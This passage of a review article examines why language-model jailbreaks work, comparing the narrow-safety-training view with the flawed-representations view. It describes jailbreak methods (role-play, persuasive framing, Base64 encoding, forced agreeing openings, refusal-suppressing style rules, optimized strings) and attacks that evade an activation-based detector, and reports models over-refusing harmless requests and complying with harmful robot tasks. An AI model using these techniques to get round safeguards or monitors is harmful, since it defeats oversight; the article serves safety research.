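# Why jailbreaks work: gaps in safety training or flaws in how language models represent context

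## Safety training, jailbreaks and internal representations

A jailbreak is a prompt altered so that a language model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons or breaking into computers, and users have been finding ways around that training since the first public releases. Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks work. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attributed them to safety training that covers too few kinds of input and conflicts with other things the model has learned to do. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argued that the cause is how models represent prompts internally. On a third view, the model represents the harm adequately, but its refusal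 does not depend on that representation.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue text of almost any sort, in many languages and formats, and has no special tendency to refuse requests.

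Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimization, it learns to give more probability to replies that people or another AI model preferred and less to those they rejected. Special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It uses the same two methods, with examples that either pair harmful requests with refusals or rank a refusal above a compliant answer.

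A language model generates a refusal token by token, like any other text. A standard model has no separate component that screens requests. It refuses when the opening words of a refusal, such as an apology, are more probable than the opening words of an answer, so anything in the prompt that changes those probabilities can change whether the model refuses.

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, often because of a single alarming word. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OpenAI introduced a different form of safety training, "safe-completions", with its GPT-5 models, partly because a yes-or-no decision works badly for borderline topics. This training aims for a safe answer instead of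 sorting users' intentions into good and bad. A model trained this way may explain a point of biology in general terms but leave out actionable steps. To jailbreak it, an attacker has to draw out the missing detail, and there may be no refusal to overcome.

Developers also put safeguards around the model, such as monitors, which are classifiers that analyze the model's text or internal activity and flag harmful use. For example, OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that monitor the model's activations in sensitive subject areas and can stop an answer midway. An attack on the finished product has to get past these safeguards too, so testing the model alone can give very different results from testing the product.

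### Four kinds of jailbreak

The oldest widely shared jailbreaks use role-play. The prompt sets up a character or fictional scene in which the usual restrictions supposedly do not apply, and presents the harmful request as part of the story. Some include several paragraphs of instructions about how the character must behave.

Persuasive rewriting keeps the request in plain language but adds reasons to answer it. The writer may claim a professional need, appeal to a good purpose, or use other arguments that tend to persuade people. Such a prompt looks ordinary, and a reader would often have trouble telling it from a sincere question by a nurse or a security engineer.

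Encoding, or obfuscation, changes the form of a request. The attacker puts it into a cipher or a computer encoding, translates it into a language that is rare online, replaces sensitive words with synonyms or splits them into fragments. The attack works only if the model is capable enough to recover the meaning. A weak model doesn't understand the prompt and gives no useful answer, so greater ability creates a new vulnerability.

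A search program produces machine-optimized strings by adding text to a harmful request and changing that text repeatedly, keeping the changes that make the reply more likely to open by agreeing. The finished string often looks like gibberish to a person. The version of the program that Zhang and colleagues used needs access to the model's parameters to calculate how each change would affect the output, but an attacker can prepare a string on a model with public parameters and then try it on a closed one.

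In all four cases, the attacker wants the model to answer correctly, because a wrong answer would not be useful. A successful jailbreak therefore elicits something the model is able to do. Wei and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on adversarial examples, where a small change to an input makes a classifier give a wrong answer.

### Contextual representations

Current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer then updates every token's list using that list and the lists of all earlier tokens, so $x_i^{(\ell)}$, the list for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, depends only on $x_1^{(\ell-1)}$ through $x_i^{(\ell-1)}$. The list for a token at a given layer is called its contextual representation because it reflects the context as well as the token itself.

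When a language model reads "How do I kill a Python process?", it has not yet processed "Python process" at the token "kill", so its representation there is the same as in a question about murder that starts with the same words. At "process", it can combine the words and represent the programming sense of "kill". Researchers who want a representation of a whole request therefore read the activations near its end, either at the last word of the user's instruction or at the marker tokens that follow it. Angell and colleagues read theirs at the last marker token, four-fifths of the way through the layers, or layer 25 in a 32-layer model. The model's next-token prediction comes from the final layer at that same position.

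A representation in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

In a toy model with only two numbers per token, two harmful requests might give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), which average to (5, 2). Two harmless ones might give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 1). The difference between the averages, (3, 1), is the direction. Multiplying a prompt's activation by the direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a score for how far the prompt lies along it. The harmful prompts score 3×4 + 1×3 = 15 and 19, and the harmless ones 5 and 9, so a cut-off of 12 separates them. A new prompt at (4, 1)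 would score 13, just on the harmful side.

Researchers can also use the same direction to change a model's activations. Adding (3, 1) to the harmless point (1, 2) moves it to (4, 3), exactly where one of the harmful prompts was. Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of each point that lies along (3, 1). Both (4, 3) and (1, 2) then land on (−0.5, 1.5), so the rest of the network would process the two prompts identically. Real activations never line up this neatly, but the arithmetic is the same. If adding or removing a direction changes a model's behavior, that is evidence that the direction plays a part in producing the behavior. Researchers have found one such direction for refusing and another for harmfulness, and much of the argument about jailbreaks concerns how the two are related.

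A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run many prompts from two labelled groups through the model, record the activations $x$ at one layer and token, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one group and negative for the other. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations at that point contain information that separates the groups, and a weighted sum can extract it.

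A probe's success does not show that the rest of the network uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires an intervention of the kind just described. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with harmfulness. If all the harmful training examples mention weapons and none of the harmless ones do, a probe that detects only weapon vocabulary will classify those examples correctly but mislabel a harmless request for help baking a cake in the shape of a bomb.

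Probes and similar detectors can also fail under attack. Zhang and colleagues tested one that compares a prompt's activations with a "refusal vector", a direction associated with replies that begin with an apology. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and used a search program to look for strings that would both draw a harmful answer and lower the detector's reading. The attacks succeeded 81% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, both 7-billion-parameter models, and the detector caught almost none of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker can hide the signal in parts of the network that the detector does not measure. If they are right, a low reading on one direction does not prove that the activations contain no information about harm.

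### Training distributions and distribution shift

A classifier may do poorly on cases unlike the ones it learned from. Suppose an office trains a spam filter on last year's mail, which the staff have marked as spam or not. The filter learns a weight for each word, so that "prize" counts towards spam and a colleague's name counts against it. The training distribution is the range of cases from which these examples come. On new mail of the same sort, the filter will do about as well as it did in training. Then some spammers start writing in Portuguese, and others put their text inside a picture. This change is called distribution shift, and it makes the filter's good record on last year's mail a poor guide to how well it will work now. The filter might still catch some of the new spam by luck, if the Portuguese messages contain familiar links.

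The two tricks need different fixes. The Portuguese words reach the filter, but it has no weights for them, and a few hundred marked examples would supply some. The filter counts words, so it never receives text inside a picture. To catch those messages, someone has to change what the filter takes in, because marking more of them would have no effect.

An input to a language model is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the examples used in a given stage of training. For jailbreaks, the relevant stage is usually safety training. A request in an obscure encoding may be unlike anything in the safety training data but fairly ordinary compared with the pretraining data, which included a lot of odd text from the web.

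### Scoring an attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer. This figure depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides which attempts succeeded. The crudest judges search the reply for stock phrases of refusal and count everything else as a success. But a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless. The model may misread an encoded request, continue a role-play's story without providing what was asked for, or give steps that would not work. Angell and colleagues note evidence that jailbreaks considerably reduce the quality of a model's answers, so such cases are common enough to matter.

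Suppose that out of 100 jailbreak attempts, the model refuses 40, gives a usable harmful answer to 15, and gives a garbled, evasive or wrong answer to the other 45. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would report a 60% success rate, even though only 15% of the attempts produced a usable harmful answer. This error also affects explanations of jailbreaks, because an attack that merely confuses the model would count as evidence about how refusal fails.

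Wei and colleagues labelled each reply as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, so that misunderstandings did not count as successes. They did not score the on-topic answers for accuracy, but their impression was that these were often accurate. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a standard judge in which a second language model compares the reply with the original harmful request and scores it from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

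Chance also affects whether a jailbreak works, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues sampled ten replies per prompt and called the average score jailbreak strength and the highest score jailbreak success. If nine replies are refusals scored 0 and the tenth scores 0.9, the prompt has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. An attacker who is willing to retry cares about the highest score. Similarly, a model passes one of OpenAI's tests only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. Even a model with a 99% chance of withstanding each attempt would pass only about 37% of the time if it faced 100 independent attempts.

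### How vulnerable current models are

The leading models have become much harder to jailbreak, but testers still find ways to do it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, describes tests of the model without its surrounding safeguards. Some of these tests used a fixed set of prompts from AI attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes Astra's high scores better evidence that its resistance extends beyond the training examples.

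Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays from the November system card that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the outside classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a biology test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the weakness in the model.

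The best comparison of whole products comes from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI's toolkit recombined parts of known attacks into several hundred thousand prompts. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. For xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300 each. These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

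The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months apart. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Protection also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, an AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of requests.

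That last finding fits the idea that models refuse well in areas where developers have trained them heavily, but poorly elsewhere. It is not conclusive, because the extra protection may come from outside classifiers or from changes in the model's representations. To find out, researchers have to examine those representations, and most do so in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The largest model that Angell and colleagues studied had 70 billion parameters and none of a commercial product's outer safeguards.

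### The question and its practical stakes

A jailbreak may work because safety training did not cover that kind of prompt, or because the model misrepresents what the prompt asks. It could also be that the model represents the request as harmful, but whether it refuses depends on something else.

Developers would build different defenses depending on which explanation is correct. If safety training has gaps in coverage, they need to train on a wider range of prompts. If the model's representations are faulty, training on more examples of refusal may not fix them, and a monitor that reads the same activations may make the same errors. If the activations do represent the harm but the model still doesn't refuse, a monitor could catch attacks that the model misses, and developers could try to train the model to base its refusals on that representation.

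## The view that safety training is too narrow or is outweighed

The argument that safety training is at fault begins with Wei and colleagues, who proposed two causes of jailbreaks in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4's release. The first, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training does not extend to. The second, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt makes following instructions or continuing text conflict with refusing. Researchers still classify jailbreaks by these causes, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2026.

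### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, including Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A large enough model learns to read Base64, and after post-training it follows instructions written that way, even though the post-training examples are mostly in ordinary language. If refusal training doesn't carry over to Base64 as well, the model will decode a harmful request and answer it like any other.

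Wei and colleagues found that Base64 worked better on the more capable of two OpenAI models, as expected, since the model has to decode the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't make sense of the Base64 requests, so 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Role-play showed the opposite trend, with the most effective prompt working on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4.

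Developers teach both instruction-following and refusal in post-training, largely in ordinary language, and the account does not explain why instruction-following extends to Base64 further than refusal does. One possible explanation is that the model answers by default and refuses only when something in the prompt triggers a refusal. Wei and colleagues observed the difference but did not establish its cause.

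Wei and colleagues also predicted that each new ability would give safety training more to cover. GPT-4 could not reliably read ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they thought a successor might. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a later model, o1, received a harmful request in ROT13. o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, decoded the message, compared it with the safety rules OpenAI had taught it, and refused. This shows that a new ability can help a model refuse, but one example is little evidence of how often that happens. OpenAI did, however, also report strong generalization to out-of-distribution cases. Wei and colleagues had argued only that scale alone would not fix the problem, and had called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model.

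### Competing objectives

A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives can be an ordinary-looking prompt in plain English. One example from Wei and colleagues tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless by itself, and post-training penalizes the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it obeys. In pretraining text, a refusal almost never follows such a phrase, so the model goes on to answer. Another example sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. The model follows the rules, starts an answer, and is then unlikely to switch to a refusal partway through.

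Wei and colleagues trace the problem to what training rewards. They point to the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which adjusts the model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(z)\right].$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability before this stage of training. The reply's score is $r$. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and $\gamma$ sets the reward for still predicting $z$, a passage of pretraining text. So training also rewards the model for staying close to its earlier version, even while it learns to refuse.

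A short calculation shows how this can defeat a refusal. Without the last term, the model that maximizes the expression satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the score favors refusing a certain harmful request strongly enough that training multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1,000. If the earlier model gave one refusal for every ten answers, the trained model gives 100 refusals for every answer. If the reply has already opened with a phrase of agreement, the earlier model might give one refusal for every 100,000 answers, and the trained model would give only one for every 100. Safety training has the same effect in both cases, but the opening phrase outweighs it by cutting the odds of a refusal by a factor of 10,000.

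In this calculation, the model has already learned all it can from the score on this exact prompt, so unfamiliar input is not the cause of the failure. More examples with the same scores would not help. Increasing the difference in score between refusing and answering, or reducing $\beta$, would help, though either change could make the model refuse too often or write worse.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) defines competing objectives and mismatched generalization in terms of training data. Competing objectives arise where the examples of helpful replies overlap with the examples of harmful ones. Mismatched generalization arises in the parts of the pretraining data that these later examples do not cover. The paper adds a third category, lack of robustness, for kinds of harmful request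 that have too few examples in safety training, so that a small change to the prompt can get the model to answer. This category differs from mismatched generalization in degree, since it involves too few examples rather than none.

### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting a request, including an unaltered version for comparison, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They began with 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from a set Anthropic had collected by having people try to provoke harmful replies. The developers had used examples like these in safety training, which made it harder to get the models to comply with them.

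The researchers then ran the three best attacks against GPT-4 and Claude on another 317 requests. GPT-4 had written these, and the researchers kept only those that neither model would answer without an attack. They did not look at this set until they had collected the results, so they could not have tuned the attacks to it.

When the 32 requests were unaltered, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. The attack that combined the most techniques got harmful answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude. On the 317 held-out requests, the rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each of the three models.

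These models are long out of date, but the control experiments are still useful because they changed one element of an attack at a time. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unaltered | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Control: reply must open with a greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
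| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Control: only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Control: only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |

The reversed rules are the most convincing control. Both prompts list rules in much the same form, yet one worked on eight requests to GPT-4 and the other on none. The oddity of receiving a list of rules cannot explain that difference, so the content of the rules must matter. The control for the opening phrase supports a similar conclusion for GPT-4, but the evidence is weaker, with seven successes against two. It provides no evidence for Claude because neither version worked.

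Both results would be expected if jailbreaks work through competing objectives, but they don't show that this is the mechanism. A phrase of agreement might also change how the model represents the request, and the replies would look the same.

The Base64 results only partly fit mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but for GPT-4, encoding only the request worked for three requests and encoding only the reply worked for two. For Claude, encoding only the reply worked more often. Most of the effect appeared only when both were in Base64. They suggest that the part of the reply already written influences whether the model refuses, as it does with the opening phrase. If so, their main example of mismatched generalization also depends on how the reply begins. GPT-4 refused 66% of the requests in the full Base64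 attack, so its safety training did extend to Base64 much of the time.

Claude's response to role-play is better evidence of narrow training. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, though other attacks still worked. Claude also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when it was asked inside one of these role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to refuse the format, whatever the request.

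The main weakness of the case is that Wei and colleagues could not see the training data. They thought it likely that safety training contained no requests in Base64, and described their confirmation of this as indirect. Without the data, anyone can explain a successful attack afterward as out-of-distribution and a failed one as covered by training. The explanation is testable only if someone knows beforehand what the safety training contained.

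### Later evidence

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, dealt with this problem by doing the safety training themselves. They fine-tuned the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,000 plain harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, paired with refusals, and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. A smaller training set had 800 and 2,500. They then tested other plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak: role-play, a cipher-style prompt, requests in the past tense, and persuasion.

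Even the model with the smaller training set refused plain requests well, but both models did poorly against the jailbreaks. This supports mismatched generalization much more firmly than the 2023 experiments could. The past-tense result is especially informative because a question about how people once did something is easy to understand without decoding.

Wang and colleagues also sampled up to 128 replies to each jailbreak and counted only the safest one. This cut the attack success rate by an average of 60%, and they inferred that the model had the knowledge to refuse but that its training did not bring it out reliably. The inference seems weak to the extent that it depends on so many attempts, because a model that refused only 3% of the time would have about a 98% chance of refusing at least once in 128 independent attempts.

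They also found that the model's activations for jailbreaks were mixed in with those for harmless requests. Narrow safety training may therefore make the model vulnerable to jailbreaks by leaving it with a poor representation of disguised requests.

A much larger change of format exposes a similar gap in current models. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on how they sent commands. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but refused in none of its trials on a physical robot. Sun and colleagues connect the result to the failure that Wei and colleagues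 described, although these were not jailbreaks, since the researchers used little or no adversarial prompting.

Some of the drop in refusals has other causes. A model that sees the scene through a camera may not recognize an object, which was the most common failure on the physical robot. Giving the models a list of the objects did not raise refusals in simulation, but a model can know an object's name without working out the danger. The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 physical-robot runs where they went ahead with the burner task, although they cite those hazards in text.

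The clearest case is a task whose instruction amounts to stabbing a baby doll. With the same list of objects, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every text sample but attempted the stabbing in every simulated trial. Stabbing a doll does little harm, so the case matters only because the model stopped refusing when the format changed.

The best later evidence for competing objectives comes from experiments on the internal parts of models. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters each. They used a jailbreak whose success depends on whether a phrase inviting an answer is inside the user's turn or just after it. They switched off individual attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They called heads "safety heads" if switching them off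 made the jailbreak succeed more often, and "continuation heads" if switching them off made it succeed less often.

Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. The jailbreak worked on Llama 2 for 16% of one set of 520 harmful requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64%. The researchers also built a defense that strengthens the safety heads' influence relative to the continuation heads'. On another set of requests, it lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 26% to 11%. Using randomly chosen heads instead lowered it only to 24%, so the choice of heads matters.

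This is causal evidence of a conflict that Wei and colleagues could only infer from the models' replies. It covers two small models and a jailbreak designed around continuing text, so it may not apply to role-play or persuasion. The safety heads' role is also uncertain. Deng and colleagues asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful. They reversed the usual responses so that a habit of refusing would not produce the right judgment. Switching off Llama 2's safety heads lowered the share of harmful requests it identified from 89% to about 52%. This suggests that the heads that oppose continuation in Llama 2 also help it recognize harm. Qwen's safety heads seemed to control refusal itself.

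### Combining techniques

The strongest attacks in 2023 combined several techniques. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa tested whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed together. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason about safety before answering. They presented harmful material as a teaching contrast with a harmless answer, gave the model an expert role, and asked it to assess its own answer. They prepared 70 requests, ten in each of seven categories such as malware and fraud.

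The teaching contrast alone had an attack success rate of 14.3%, compared with 71.4% for the full combination. Shida and colleagues see this as support for mismatched generalization. They argue that safety training taught the model to resist each technique, but that there are too many possible combinations for training to cover.

The percentages are based on little data. Each rate matches the share of seven categories in which an attack succeeded, so 14.3% means one category and 71.4% means five. The researchers reported a separate result for only one of the three techniques, the teaching contrast. Adding the expert role to it led to success in two categories, and adding self-assessment instead led to success in five, as many as all three techniques together. Self-assessment might have done nearly as well alone, so the comparison doesn't establish that the model resisted each technique on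 its own.

Even with better data, a jump of this size could have a cause other than a limit of generalization. The separate effects of two techniques can combine to produce a similar jump, even if the model is perfectly familiar with the combination. In the earlier example, the trained model gives 100 refusals for every answer. If each technique makes the odds of an answer 20 times higher, either one alone leaves five refusals for every answer, a success rate of about 17%. Together they raise the odds 400 times, which gives four answers for every refusal, or 80%.

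In their 2023 experiments, Wei and colleagues tested three jailbreak techniques both separately and together. On GPT-4, the opening phrase succeeded on 22% of requests, the rules against refusal on 25% and Base64 on 34%, while the combination succeeded on 56%. If the three had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 61% of requests, so the combination did no better than trying them one after another. On Claude, the combination did better, succeeding on 66% against an expected 48%. With only 32 requests, neither comparison is precise.

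Shida and colleagues also suggest that the extra tasks overload the model and leave less capacity for judging safety. This differs from a gap in training because overload could make a model fail even on a combination it had seen many times. Replacing the self-assessment with an equally demanding task that gives no reason to answer would test this. If the attack still worked, overload would be the better explanation. A test for a gap in training could train a model on some combinations and check whether it resisted others that applied equal pressure. The April study ran neither test, so it shows that combined attacks can work but doesn't explain why.

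### Jailbreaks as goal misgeneralization

Some people think jailbreaks reveal a deeper failure, in which the model has learned the wrong rule. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralization as when a system keeps its abilities outside its training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated agent has to visit several spheres in a certain order, and during training it always has an expert partner who does so. The agent may learn to follow the partner. This works during training, but if the agent is later given a partner who takes the wrong order, it follows that partner just as skillfully.

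Andreoletti applies this idea to language models in the essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. Models are meant to learn not to help people do serious, foreseeable harm. This rule is simple, pretraining text is full of it, and no one rewarded the models for giving out nerve agent recipes. Companies also have strong reasons to fix jailbreaks. Yet changing the language, tense or file format of a harmful request can still get a model to answer it. Andreoletti concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule that produce the right refusals on the training examples. Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless question in role-play form would fit this conclusion well.

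One commenter replied that a model can be fooled without having bad values. Many jailbreaks invent circumstances in which answering would be the right thing to do, so a model that treats the story as true and answers has made a reasonable moral decision based on false information. The commenter also took the success of such stories as evidence that models have absorbed a moral system, since otherwise the stories would give them no reason to answer.

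This is a good reply for jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. It doesn't explain why encoding a request in Base64 works, because the encoding gives the model no false reason to help. Andreoletti's reading also has trouble with Base64, since it assumes that the model knows the request is harmful. A model that decodes the words but fails to represent the harm may have learned the right rule but be unable to apply it. "Goal" may also be the wrong word. The 2021 paper reserves it for behavior directed at an end, and a model could refuse out of a habit tied to certain kinds of prompt. The paper compares goal misgeneralization to supervised learning with unreliable features, where a model performs well in training by relying on a cue that later fails. That comparison fits jailbreaks without requiring the model to have a goal.

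## The view that contextual representations are flawed

A model can follow a rule against complying with harmful requests only if it represents those requests as harmful. Angell and colleagues hypothesize that jailbreaks interfere with this by exploiting some flaw in how the model represents the prompt in context, though they don't claim to know the mechanism.

Nobody has located such a flaw, so Angell and colleagues tested a prediction of this view. If such flaws exist, two models that represent prompts similarly should share many of them, and a jailbreak that works on one should tend to work on the other. Jailbreaks should transfer less often between models with very different representations.

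The researchers cite the "platonic representation hypothesis", proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, as a reason to expect models to resemble each other. It holds that models trained on different data, and even on different media such as text and images, are converging on similar internal representations of the world. If so, separately built models may also be converging on the same weaknesses.

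### Two versions of the claim

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeed "not merely" because safety training fails to generalize out-of-distribution, but because of "a more fundamental flaw in contextual representations". Because they wrote "merely", their conclusion is compatible with Wei and colleagues' account, since jailbreaks could exploit both gaps in safety training and a flaw in the representations.

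The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a new title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, and a different conclusion. In the abstract, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) argue that transfer comes from "shared representations rather than incidental flaws" and deny that it is "a fragile byproduct of safety training". The abstract no longer contains the sentence about why jailbreaks succeed.

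The new claim is narrower because it covers only why a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. It also leaves less room for the safety-training view, since "not merely" allowed that view to be part of the explanation and "rather than" excludes it. But in a February talk about the ICLR paper, Angell (2026) described jailbreaks as exploiting "some sort of lack of generalization in the model". Wei and colleagues could have said much the same, so Angell apparently doesn't regard flawed representations and narrow safety training as rival explanations.

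### Measuring jailbreak strength

Angell and colleagues studied 20 safety-trained open-weight models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Seven were from Meta's Llama 3 family, seven from Google's Gemma and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers used every combination of 33 jailbreak strategies and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model replied to each prompt ten times, so the judge had about two million replies to score.

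A prompt's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest score. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a researcher who took a single reply could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success. Angell now thinks ten replies are far too few. Later work that Angell described in the talk used 10,000 replies per request and found harmful requests that, without a jailbreak, drew a harmful answer only about once in 1,000 or 5,000 attempts.

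### Measuring how alike two models are

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues looked at which prompts have activations close together in each one, a method they took from Huh and colleagues. Comparing the activations number by number would not work, because the smallest Llama model in the study uses 2,048 numbers per token and the largest ones use 8,192. Even in models of the same size, there is no reason to expect the tenth number in one to mean the same as the tenth number in the other.

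They ran 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, through each model. For every prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token and found the 100 other prompts whose activations were nearest. Drawing a link from each prompt to each of its 100 nearest neighbors gives a graph with a million links. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is the number of links in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

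$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

With only five prompts and two neighbors each, every graph would have 10 links. If two such graphs share 6 links, each has 4 of its own, so there are 14 different links in all and the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. Identical graphs would score 1. On the full set of prompts, two unrelated graphs would share about 1% of their links by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005.

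This measure depends only on each prompt's neighbors. Doubling every activation in a model or rotating the whole space would not change those neighbors, so the similarity would stay the same.

Angell and colleagues chose harmless prompts so that their measure of similarity would not depend on any refusal mechanism, which such prompts should not trigger. An audience member at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet would refuse harmful requests only after it. Angell accepted that such cases are possible, but replied that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass. If similarity on ordinary text still predicts which jailbreaks transfer, then the model's representations in general seem to be involved, not just some part that deals with harm.

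The researchers read the activations four-fifths of the way through the layers because that point best predicted transfer, so the correlation they report is probably somewhat stronger than it would have been if they had chosen the layer in advance.

### The correlation between similarity and transfer

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicts whether it succeeds on another, the target. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of the target's ten replies scored 0.5 or more. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful prompt was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

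For example, four prompts might have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and only the 0.9 and 0.4 prompts might succeed on the target. Of the four possible pairs of a successful and an unsuccessful prompt, the successful prompt is stronger in three (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.1, and 0.4 against 0.1), so the AUROC is 0.75. Since only the order matters, the AUROC can be high even if nearly every jailbreak fails on the target, as long as the few that work were the strongest on the source.

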